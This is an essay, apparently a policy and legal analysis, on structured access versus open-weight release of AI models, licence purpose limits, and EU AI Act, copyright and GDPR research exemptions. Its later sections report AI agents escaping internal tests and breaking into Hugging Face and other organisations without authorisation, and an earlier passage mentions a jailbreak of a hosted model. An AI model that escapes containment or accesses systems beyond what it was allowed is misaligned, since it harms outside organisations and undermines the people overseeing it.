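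Providing access is also harder for small developers. Shevlane notes that many academic laboratories may not be able to afford to run a model for others. The university hospital that trained the depression model could upload the weights in an afternoon, but hosting the model, vetting its users and reading the logs would need permanent staff. Shevlane proposes a shared platform, a kind of GitHub for structured access, where experts would set the conditions for many developers' models. This would solve the cost problem, but it would give the platform great power over who could use the models.

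Some providers avoid judging users by selling something narrower than the model. Anthropic's Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans to put the model into partners' defence tools too. Customers of such tools get part of the model's benefit but cannot ask it for an attack. Like the mathematics tutor, this approach suits routine work better than research, where people want to try things that nobody has built a tool for.

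### Sudden withdrawal

A provider that can cut off a misuser can also cut off everyone else. In June 2026, after a US export directive, Anthropic cut off all users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Security teams that relied on Mythos lost access although they had broken no rules, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the models returned on 1 July.

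The episode also supports structured access. The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable came back with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Anthropic could make that repair for every user at once. Contracts could reduce the damage from losing access by promising notice or an older model as a substitute, but they could not guarantee that a government would never intervene. That is a good reason for a hospital or a long scientific study to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even a weaker one.

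### Disclosure to the provider

To get access, people have to tell a company what they are working on. A scientist may reveal an unpublished idea, and a security team an unrepaired flaw in its own systems. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists accepting closer surveillance in return for models without filters, though Anthropic relaxes its filters rather than removing them all. Governments may also be able to see what users disclose. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* calls "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts.

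Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it began to introduce in autumn 2026. Customers store their requests and the model's answers in cloud infrastructure they control, where automated monitoring checks them. If the monitoring raises an alert, the customer's own staff review it by default. This protects an honest customer's secrets well, but if the customer's management is behind the misuse, the reviewers work for the suspects, and Anthropic has to rely on its automated systems to notice.

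## The view that published models should carry no purpose limits

A researcher who runs a model on their own computer does not have to explain their work to a provider. Supporters of open release value that independence, and some argue that a published model should carry no limits on purpose, so that anyone could use it without permission and its developer would have no say in what they did with it. If someone uses a model to commit fraud, they say, the police should pursue the fraud, just as they would if the fraudster had used a telephone.

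The view that published models should carry no purpose limits comes from open-source software. Its supporters defended it more urgently in the summer of 2026, first when a US directive took two of Anthropic's hosted models offline, and then when American officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models.

### The open-source rule

*The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), a widely used definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), requires that a licence not stop anyone from using a program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The OSI explains that it wants commercial users to join the community. A research-only licence like the one for the first LLaMA therefore does not meet the definition, and neither would a licence that banned only surveillance.

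The definition also rules out licences that exclude particular people or groups. A licence may remind users that export laws apply to them, but it may not incorporate those laws into its own terms. Everyone who receives a copy gets the same rights without signing anything. This suits files that people copy freely, because nobody has to check whether a new recipient's purpose is allowed.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) objected when Meta called Llama 2 open source. Its *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* argued that nobody can know in advance what people will do with a technology, good or bad. It gave the example of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, which people now use in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets. The OSI thought that uses Meta's policy ruled out, in areas such as controlled substances and critical infrastructure, might be highly beneficial. It even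 worried about a clause telling users to follow the law, because laws differ between countries and some are unjust.

The Open Source Initiative later extended the rule to AI. Under its Open Source AI Definition, people must be free to use a system, including its weights, for any purpose "without having to ask for permission".

These rules only settle what developers may call open source. The OSI objected to Meta calling Llama open source, but did not question its wish to stop competitors from using the model. A developer who doesn't care about the label can still set whatever limits it likes, so the case against purpose limits also needs arguments about their effects.

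### Punishing the act

Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, a free program for running websites. He argues in *Responsibility follows control* that if someone used Drupal to run a fraudulent site, the site's owner would be responsible, not the Drupal project. He would divide responsibility for AI in the same way. Developers would be responsible for testing a model and deciding to release it, and download sites for recording where files came from. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can access and do, and users for deliberate misuse.

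Buytaert once wanted a software equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, but no longer sees drug approval as the example to follow. Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, while people use a general-purpose model for many purposes. Buytaert now prefers the rules for cars, under which manufacturers meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and a bar can be liable for serving a customer who is already drunk. This approach is almost the opposite of the public list of permitted purposes that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want.

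Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer at Mozilla, similarly argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* that one developer can build a scam-call operation and another a nurse-advice hotline on the same open model, and that the difference lies in the software around it. Krikorian adds that a provider's power to cut off access comes from its contract with its customers, and that the people whom critics of open models fear were never customers. The claim about customers goes too far, since criminals can open accounts with hosted providers too, but it is true of anyone who already has a capable model on their own machine.

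US policy partly follows this approach. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, a June 2026 executive order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled computer crimes under existing laws. The order also states that it does not authorise the government to require a licence to release a model.

Supporters also argue that purpose limits mostly burden people who obey them. A hospital's lawyers may advise against using a model because its list of forbidden uses is vague, while a fraudster will not read the list. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* makes the same argument against the proposed US restrictions, which it says would leave Chinese models available to everyone except law-abiding Americans. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed on this point in July 2026, writing that a ban would do nothing to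 prevent misuse because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

But sometimes the worry is about a legitimate business. The insurer that wants to run the depression model on its applicants has lawyers who read licences, and a clear ban on that use might well stop the insurer.

### Scrutiny from outside

On 24 July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. By the time Buytaert wrote about it, it had more than 230 signatories, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI and Google. The letter argues that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that open weights let many researchers examine a model and develop safeguards for it. For example, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could study the safety of a system close to the strongest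 of its time.

Open weights also help researchers repeat each other's experiments. A second team can download the same file and run the same test years later, whereas the provider of a hosted model may have changed or retired it. However, the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* warns that users may be unable to audit a model fully if its developer keeps the training data and code secret.

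Many signatories would gain if the letter's requests were met. ComplexDiscovery points out that Nvidia sells the hardware on which people run downloaded models, and that Meta and Mistral publish open weights. Amodei, whose company sells hosted models, did not sign and doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

The letter defends downloadable weights, a weaker position than the OSI's. Meta signed it and then published Muse Spark Open with an acceptable use policy. Outsiders can examine that model too, so the argument from scrutiny does not rule out every purpose limit. It applies mainly to limits that could restrict testers. For example, a researcher who tests whether a model will write malicious code may be breaking a rule meant for criminals.

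### Protection against losing access

The June 2026 directive barred only foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic cut off everyone to comply, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the US government had in effect found a "kill switch".

Europeans had already been worrying about such a switch. Three days after the directive, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for greater and more open European digital autonomy. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, wrote in *Mozilla President* (2026) that the suspension had "unnerved governments and companies around the world", and praised Canada and the EU for making open source part of their technology strategies. The Next Web reported that the episode had strengthened the sales pitch of Mistral, a French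 developer whose open-weight models customers can run on their own machines. *Fable & Mythos, Export Control, and the Case for Openness*, by the French consultancy inno3, adds that genuinely published models are in principle outside US export controls.

A month later, Hugging Face had a different problem with hosted models while investigating an attack on its systems by AI agents. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse the attack log of more than 17,000 events with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests as if they came from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. They finished in hours what would usually take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. OpenAI later disclosed that the attackers were its own models, which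 had escaped from a test.

Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which sets no purpose limits, so the defenders did not have to check whether they were allowed to feed attack code to the model. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* suggests another remedy. Hugging Face could have given a provider verifiable evidence that the logs came from its own systems, and the provider could have granted a narrow exception. Both sides would have needed to prepare in advance, since even Anthropic's quickest tier of trusted access has a two-day target for decisions.

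Independence from a provider is a strong reason to publish weights, but a licence that bans fraud does not let anyone switch off a downloaded copy. Licences that exclude people support the Open Source Initiative's position better. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Initiative complained that newer Llama licences shut out people in the European Union without explanation. A European company that obeyed such a licence would lose the model just as if a provider had closed its account.

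### Weights as speech

In the United States, supporters of open release also appeal to the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech from the government. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish the principle that "code is speech". The EFF argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns.

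Weights differ from the code in those cases. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues instead that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to count as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would uphold a restriction only if it served a compelling interest by narrow means.

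A federal appeals court considered a related question in February 2026, in a case about designs for 3D-printed guns. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the court accepted that code could be protected speech, but found that the company behind the designs had not shown that its own code was expressive. An AI developer would probably also have difficulty showing that a model's weights are expressive, because they are a file of several billion numbers that nobody can read.

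Even if the argument succeeded, it would mainly protect the act of publishing. A rule like Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's, under which some developers must wait for an authority's decision before releasing a model, would be hard to defend in an American court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights count as speech. Laws against fraud and discrimination would still apply to users. A private developer could still write a restrictive licence, because the First Amendment binds only the government.

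### Misuse that stays hidden

The police can only pursue harm that someone notices. Victims of scam calls usually find out that their money is gone, and investigators do not need to know which model wrote the script. But a job applicant rejected because of a hidden hepatitis prediction does not know there is anything to report.

Buytaert would put duties on the companies that build AI products, because they control the permissions and can keep logs. On the same principle, a government could require every employer to record what its hiring software predicts, whatever model it uses. Inspectors could then look for the hepatitis prediction without tracing any weights. This would make hidden misuse by companies easier to find, but it would not reveal what a person does alone with a downloaded model. The signatories of the open letter concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

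### Data given for another purpose

The patients who gave their voices to psychiatric research did not agree to every other use. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI lets developers who cannot share their training data describe it instead, so the hospital would not have to publish the recordings. But to meet the definition, it would still have to let people use the model for any purpose, including insurance. An early draft of the definition called responsible use "a separate conversation" and supported discussing it, including through government regulation.

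Supporters can reply that the law should forbid insurers from predicting applicants' illnesses from their voices. This would protect applicants better than a limit on one model, because it would also cover a model the insurer trained on its own customers. The law would do less for the patients, who may not want their recordings to help an insurer anywhere, including in countries without such a law. The hospital could protect them by keeping the model private, since the open-source definitions don't require it to publish.

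### Exceptions for the most dangerous models

Punishment after the fact would come too late to stop a pandemic. Amodei worries that capable enough models could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. The open letter calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", and the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) also recommends targeted measures against demonstrated harms. A government that followed this advice strictly could not act before the first catastrophe.

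As an exception, Buytaert would let a government block a release if it had clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or similar harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but thought one eventually would.

The second condition may be harder to meet. If a Chinese laboratory is about to publish a comparable model, an American ban achieves little, and a government applying Buytaert's test would have to allow the American release too. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and admits that the tests would work only if they were global. Amodei also calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", so the two disagree less about ordinary models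 than about who must produce the evidence. Buytaert's test requires the government to prove the danger before it can block a release, while Amodei would make testing a condition of releasing any sufficiently capable model.

Others look for a middle course. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release and would use a risk assessment to decide how open each model should be. Hedlin (2026) concedes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often remove a model's safeguards, but opposes a ban because Chinese models would take over the market. Hedlin wants the US government to promise American developers tens of billions of dollars, paid only when they deliver open-weight models that meet set criteria for performance and safety.

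## Does a research exemption survive publication?

European AI and copyright law exempts scientific researchers from several duties. The hospital group that built the depression model could rely on these exemptions while it trained the model and tested it on its own recordings. If it then published the model, the group would need to know whether the exemptions still protected it, and a company that downloaded the files would want to know whether they protected the company too.

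### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, the people or organisations that develop an AI system or a general-purpose model and place it on the market, or put it into service, under their own name. A system is a model together with other parts, such as a user interface. Placing something on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting a system into service means supplying it directly to its first user, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. That definition does not mention commercial activity.

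Researchers who publish have four exemptions to consider under the EU AI Act. Three are in Article 2, and the July 2026 amendments did not change them. The fourth, in Article 53(2), concerns general-purpose models.

| Provision | What it exempts | What publication does |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models developed and "put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Disputed, because the wording does not mention placing on the market |
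| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, except testing in real-world conditions | Ends the exemption, if publishing counts as placing on the market |
| Article 2(12) | Systems under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice or carry special transparency duties | Required |
| Article 53(2) | Providers of open-source general-purpose models, from some documentation duties, unless the model poses a systemic risk | Required, including the weights |

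The research exemptions fit work that stays inside a laboratory, while the open-source exemptions apply only to released work. A scientist who publishes a model moves from the research exemptions to the open-source ones, and may not qualify for either.

### The argument that publishing ends the exemption

Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that research exemptions often do not survive publication. Article 2(6) covers only putting something into service, so it protects a group that uses its own system for research or hands it directly to a collaborator. Uploading the same files to GitHub or Hugging Face could instead count as placing them on the market. Article 2(8) does not help, because it stops applying once a system or model is placed on the market. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, encourages authors to publish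 their code and models, so researchers could lose an exemption by following good scientific practice.

Wernick and Meding consider whether publication counts as part of the research. They cite a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation, and note that a group can finish its investigation without uploading anything. This is the weakest step in their argument, since other scientists often need the files to check the result.

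Medical devices can count as high-risk under the Act. If the depression software did, the hospital would need a risk management system for the software's whole life, documented data governance, and measures for accuracy and cybersecurity. Fines for breaking these rules reach €15 million. Wernick and Meding think regulators are unlikely to pursue research organisations, but expect cautious legal departments to stop some publications anyway.

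The hospital could reduce the risk by publishing only the weights, without a demonstration website where visitors upload a recording, because the high-risk rules apply to systems. It could also state that the model is for scientific research. A recruiter who then used it on job applicants would change its intended purpose and take over the provider's duties. However, the Act expects providers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a research label offers little protection if the model's dangers are obvious.

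The recruiter cannot rely on the hospital's exemption in any case, because the Act's duties depend on what each person does with the model. Those duties can therefore apply to someone who downloaded an anonymous copy and never saw the hospital's terms, though that person is just as hard to find.

The Act's definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so this exemption also ends at publication. Recital 109, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, goes further and would exempt people who develop or use models for scientific research from the provider's duties. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals are not binding on their own.

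### Whether a free upload is a commercial activity

A university that gives a model away may not be engaged in commercial activity, in which case it has not placed the model on the market. Under the Blue Guide, the EU's handbook on product rules, authorities should consider how regularly someone supplies a product, the product's characteristics and the supplier's intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists normally do not count as commercial.

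Wernick and Meding argue that excluding non-commercial bodies would defeat the Act's purpose, because the Act lists public authorities among possible providers and many high-risk uses are in public services. But a public authority that starts using a high-risk system puts it into service, which does not require commercial activity. Regulators could therefore supervise a city's welfare software without treating every university upload as commercial activity.

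Wernick and Meding also discuss two broader objections. The first is that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science, and the Act's recital 25 promises not to undermine research. The second is that product safety law, from which much of the Act derives, concerns finished products and not the output of science. They answer that the legislators already protected science through specific exemptions, and that the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which research output can create.

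The European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* come close to Wernick and Meding's view. Their examples of placing on the market include a model's first upload to a public "catalogue, hub, or repository" for direct download. The uploader, not the site that stores the files, becomes the provider. But the Commission adds that each example needs a case-by-case assessment under the Act's definitions, which refer to commercial activity.

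A start-up that publishes weights to attract customers is therefore clearly a provider. A laboratory that uploads one model alongside a paper has a good argument that it is not, though no court had tested that argument when Wernick and Meding wrote. In late 2025 the Commission, thinking mainly of medical AI, acknowledged that researchers needed guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8).

### A research-only licence forfeits the open-source exemption

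A scientist who does count as a provider can use the open-source exemptions instead only if the model's licence is free and open-source. Under recital 102, such a licence must let people "freely access, use, modify and redistribute" the model. The European Commission concludes that licences limited to research or non-commercial use do not qualify, nor do licences that require a separate agreement once a user passes a certain size. Offering a model free to academics while charging companies for it counts as monetisation, which also rules out the exemptions.

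The first LLaMA's licence would have failed this test. Muse Spark Open would probably fail too, because its revenue threshold resembles the user thresholds the Commission rejects. Muse Glimmer's Apache licence would pass.

Wernick and Meding's suggestions therefore conflict with each other. Stating that a model is only for research may help a scientist stay outside the Act's high-risk rules, but a developer who puts the same condition in the licence of a general-purpose model loses the open-source exemption.

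Some purpose limits do not forfeit the exemption. The Commission accepts terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and do not unfairly target particular groups. If authorities read Article 2(12) in the same way, the hospital could forbid insurers and recruiters from using the depression model and still have an open-source licence, but it could not restrict the model to psychiatric research. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's list of permitted purposes would also forfeit the exemption. The Open Source Initiative would reject both of the hospital's conditions.

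The exemption for general-purpose models also removes fairly few obligations. The provider doesn't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models with systemic risk get no exemption, and the Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for that category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of the largest models therefore lose nothing under this provision by choosing a research-only licence.

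Under the Commission's reading, a developer may gate downloads to verify users for safety reasons, but may not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The Commission treats collecting personal data in exchange for access like charging money, unless the data is used strictly for the model's security. The CNIL advises developers to collect contact details so that they can trace reuse. That may fit within this rule, but using the same form to find sales leads would not.

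One restriction keeps a legal effect even after the developer can no longer track copies of the model. A developer who first releases a model outside the EU can state clearly that it may not be used on the EU market. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the European Commission regards that company as the model's provider. The exclusion does not stop anyone from using the model, but it moves the provider's legal duties to the company that ignored it.

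### Copying works for research

The 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of texts, images and other data. *Copyright challenges in open-source AI development in the European Union* (Drabczyk and Tarkowski, 2026) compares them. Article 3 lets research organisations and heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. They may keep the copies for research, including to verify results, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, copy works for mining, but rights holders can opt out by reserving their rights. Users must delete the copies when the mining ends.

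Both exceptions permit copying works but not publishing the copies. Whether publication needs another legal basis therefore depends on what the files contain. A dataset of full texts reproduces the works, so its publisher needs one, such as the rights holders' permission, while a dataset of links does not contain the works. Weights are harder to classify, because a model may memorise and repeat parts of its training data. One consortium that Drabczyk and Tarkowski interviewed assumed that nobody could yet say definitively whether this happens.

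The directive allows research to involve businesses, but it excludes an organisation from Article 3 if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to the results. An open release gives nobody preferential access, because a company's competitors can download the same files on the same day.

### The LAION case

German courts have considered a dataset that companies used after its release. LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a free list of more than five billion links to web images, each with a text description. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, trained it on part of the dataset. While preparing the dataset, LAION had downloaded the images to check by computer whether each description matched its image. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued over one of his pictures, which LAION had copied from a stock photo agency whose terms forbade automated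 access.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024. It held that the German version of the research exception covered the copying, since building a dataset can be a step towards new knowledge and LAION had made the dataset available to researchers for free. The exception applied even though companies might also train commercial systems on the dataset. The court also found that Kneschke had not shown that a company controlled LAION and got preferential access.

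In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected his appeal. It found that the general exception for mining also covered the copying, because the agency's written reservation had not been machine-readable by 2021 standards. It allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

These judgments support the view that commercial use after release does not make the original copying unlawful. They do not settle whether the exemption covers publishing the photographs themselves or training a model, because LAION published only links and the courts ruled only on the copying that prepared the dataset. Anyone who downloads the photographs through those links makes new copies and needs their own legal basis. For a company, that would usually be Article 4, which requires leaving out works whose owners have opted out. As in the AI Act, the exemption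 protects the researcher but not the people who download the results.

### Publicly funded models for commercial use

Developers of European public models are less confident than the Hamburg courts. Drabczyk and Tarkowski held eight interviews with people from seven projects and found that several projects were giving up the research exception because they planned to publish. The Polish institutions behind PLLUM, a family of language models, are all research organisations and could have relied on Article 3, but they chose Article 4 because businesses were meant to use the models too. SOOFI, a German consortium, started with Article 3 and later switched for a similar reason. An interviewee explained that being a scientific institution was not enough, "because purpose matters".

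Drabczyk and Tarkowski write that all but one of the projects that mine protected works chose Article 4, but their descriptions of the individual projects are more mixed. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium building models for the official European languages, assumes that Article 3 covers its training but tries to exclude works whose owners have opted out. The Slovenian project GAMS relies on Article 3 for its web data. The study includes too few interviews to show how common each choice is, but it does show that careful lawyers disagree about the same rule.

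Public funding makes it harder to rely on the research exception. The EU's Digital Europe programme requires that companies be able to use the models it pays for, and Slovenian law requires publicly funded technology to be open source. Lawyers doubt that the exception applies when companies can use the models. If the projects rely on Article 4 instead, they have to look for opt-outs, which follow no standard format. One interviewee said that filtering out works with opt-outs written in ordinary text would use a significant part of the project's computing budget.

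Sharing datasets is even harder. The HPLT project spent €6 million cleaning web data and produced 50 terabytes of text in 200 languages, but it is unclear whether the project may give this text to other researchers. One interviewee had hoped that the right to keep copies for verification would allow it, but lawyers said the clause was too weak.

The interviewees want the research exception to depend on how a developer distributes a model instead of who trained it. A model released openly in the public interest would then fall under the exception, even if companies used it. This would remove the conflict for the consortia, but it would weaken the opt-out. If a newspaper refused to let companies train on its articles, a university could still train a model on them, and the same companies could download and sell that model.

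The Dutch project GPT-NL avoids the copyright problem by training on public domain and licensed texts. It offers its model under a free research licence or a paid commercial one, because it needs the income to continue development. The Commission treats this arrangement as monetisation, so a developer who pays for data and charges companies for the model gets no open-source exemption under the AI Act.

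### Research as a cover

Companies can also use research exemptions for work that is not really research. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) studies "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. The paper cites estimates that complying with the AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to look for exemptions.

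Article 2(6) does not clearly exclude commercial research. A company could classify work as research, keep the findings and the best scientists to itself, and bring the work under the Act only when it was ready to sell. It could also move research results into its products without checking where they came from. In "data laundering", for example, datasets made for research end up in commercial systems. Yew and colleagues compare this with Japan's use of a scientific exemption from whaling limits to kill about 330 whales a year.

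The analysis describes what companies could do. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision under such a new law and took most of their examples from other fields. Regulators can also rely on the wording in clear cases, because a system built partly for a product does not have research as its "sole purpose". Article 2(8) is more useful to a company because it covers product development until market release.

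Some scholars cited by Yew and colleagues would limit the exemption to researchers who publish their results. Publication would let others benefit from the work and check that it was research. But if Wernick and Meding are right, a laboratory that publishes its model may lose the protection that a company keeps by publishing nothing. Regulators could avoid this by treating non-commercial releases as outside the market and closely examining any company that claims the exemption for unpublished work.

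### Tests that reached outside systems

In the summer of 2026, the Commission and lawyers disagreed over the Article 2(8) exemption. During internal tests, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) reached outside systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

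The Commission's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. According to Constantin (2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*), it asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Lawyers questioned whether it could go further, because both incidents happened before the companies placed the models on the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test.

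An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The text of Article 2(8) favours Scannell. It ends the exemption when someone places a model on the market or puts it into service, and an escape is neither in the ordinary sense. The exclusion for testing in real-world conditions does not fit easily either, because the Act means planned tests of a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

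The Commission has another argument that does not depend on the escape. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, which in the Commission's guidelines starts with the main training run. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument is easier to defend for a model that the company later released, since the company is then certainly its provider, than for one that never left the laboratory. The guidelines treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, but only if the model is essential to providing a product or service to others, or affects people's rights.

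A broad reading would close part of the gap that Yew and colleagues describe, because a company could no longer rely on the word "testing" once its tests had harmed someone outside. It would also make the exemption less predictable for a university that tests agents, which would not know whether the Act applied until something had gone wrong.

In early December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

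## Does data protection law still reach a published dataset or model?

The research exemptions in the AI Act and copyright law protect the scientist who publishes, but anyone who downloads the files needs their own justification. Data protection law reaches further because its duties apply to each successive holder of personal data. The GDPR puts most of these duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. A company that downloads a dataset about identifiable people and chooses what to do with it becomes a controller, even if it has agreed to no licence. But if a file contains no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the purpose for which someone first collected the data no longer limits its use.

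### Three articles on purpose

The purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) forbids processing personal data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. But the same provision treats further processing for scientific research as compatible if it respects Article 89(1).

Article 6(4) sets the test for other changes of purpose, unless the people concerned have agreed to the new use or a law provides for it. The controller must consider, among other things, any link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect people, and safeguards such as encryption.

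Article 89(1) requires researchers to protect the people in their data, above all by using no more personal data than they need. They must also avoid identifying anyone if they can do the study without it.

*Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, a consultation draft issued in April 2026 by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, explains how the three articles fit together. Under the draft, a controller that reuses data for research does not have to carry out the Article 6(4) test, whatever it first collected the data for. A controller that collected data for research and wants to use it for something else does have to carry out the test. A shop can therefore use its customer records in a study of shopping habits without the test, but it must carry out the test before passing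 the study's data to its marketing department.

This presumption settles only whether the purposes are compatible. The controller still needs a legal basis, one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows processing. It can often keep the one it had, such as "legitimate interest", which allows processing when the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the organisation's interest. But if patients consented to one study and a second goes beyond what they agreed to, the researchers need new consent or another legal basis.

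### What counts as research

Companies have an incentive to describe their work as research. Recital 159 of the GDPR gives the term a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. A company can therefore qualify, which it cannot do under the copyright directive's research exception. The EDPB lists six factors that indicate genuine research.

| Factor | What it involves |
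|---|---|
| Method | The work follows the methods of its field, for example a research plan that tests a hypothesis |
| Ethics | The researchers follow the field's ethical standards, including on consent to take part |
| Verifiability | Others can criticise the methods, data and conclusions, and the researchers share their results, within limits such as trade secrets |
| Independence | Qualified researchers choose their own questions and methods and are free to publish |
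| Objective | The work aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also serves a commercial interest |
| Contribution | The work could add to scientific knowledge or apply it in new ways |

A controller that meets all six factors can presume that its work is research. Otherwise it has to justify the label, which gets harder with each missing factor. The EDPB's examples include a drug company's clinical trial, which counts as research because qualified researchers run it, an ethics committee reviews the plan and a journal publishes the results. A retailer's analysis of its online customers to plan its marketing does not count, because its own marketing staff do the work, nobody outside sees the results and only the company benefits.

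Scientists may lose an exemption under the AI Act by publishing, whereas sharing results helps to show that their work is research under the GDPR. But results are distinct from the underlying personal data, and the EDPB considers it normally appropriate to publish directly identifiable data only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or when the people concerned have consented.

### Publishing the dialect dataset

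In one EDPB example, a private research institute collects public social media posts to study how people write a particular dialect. It analyses the risks, adopts safeguards and relies on legitimate interest. Later it wants to use the posts to build an app that helps dialect speakers with their spelling, and to study how their writing improves. The new purpose is still research, so the institute does not need to test whether it is compatible with the original one. It only has to check that legitimate interest also covers the new project.

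So far the institute is the only controller. It has to inform the people who wrote the posts, unless contacting them would take disproportionate effort. A data protection authority can inspect the institute's work, and the people who wrote the posts can complain to an authority or go to court.

Suppose the institute then publishes the posts, with usernames, so that other linguists can check its findings. Publication is a further use of the data, and the institute is responsible for it. Under the draft guidelines, a controller may give data to a second controller for the second controller's own research, and neither has to test compatibility. An open release fits this rule poorly because the institute does not know who will receive the posts or whether they do research. For recipients who are not researchers, the institute would have to show under Article 6(4) that the release was compatible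 with its dialect study, without knowing what they will do with the posts.

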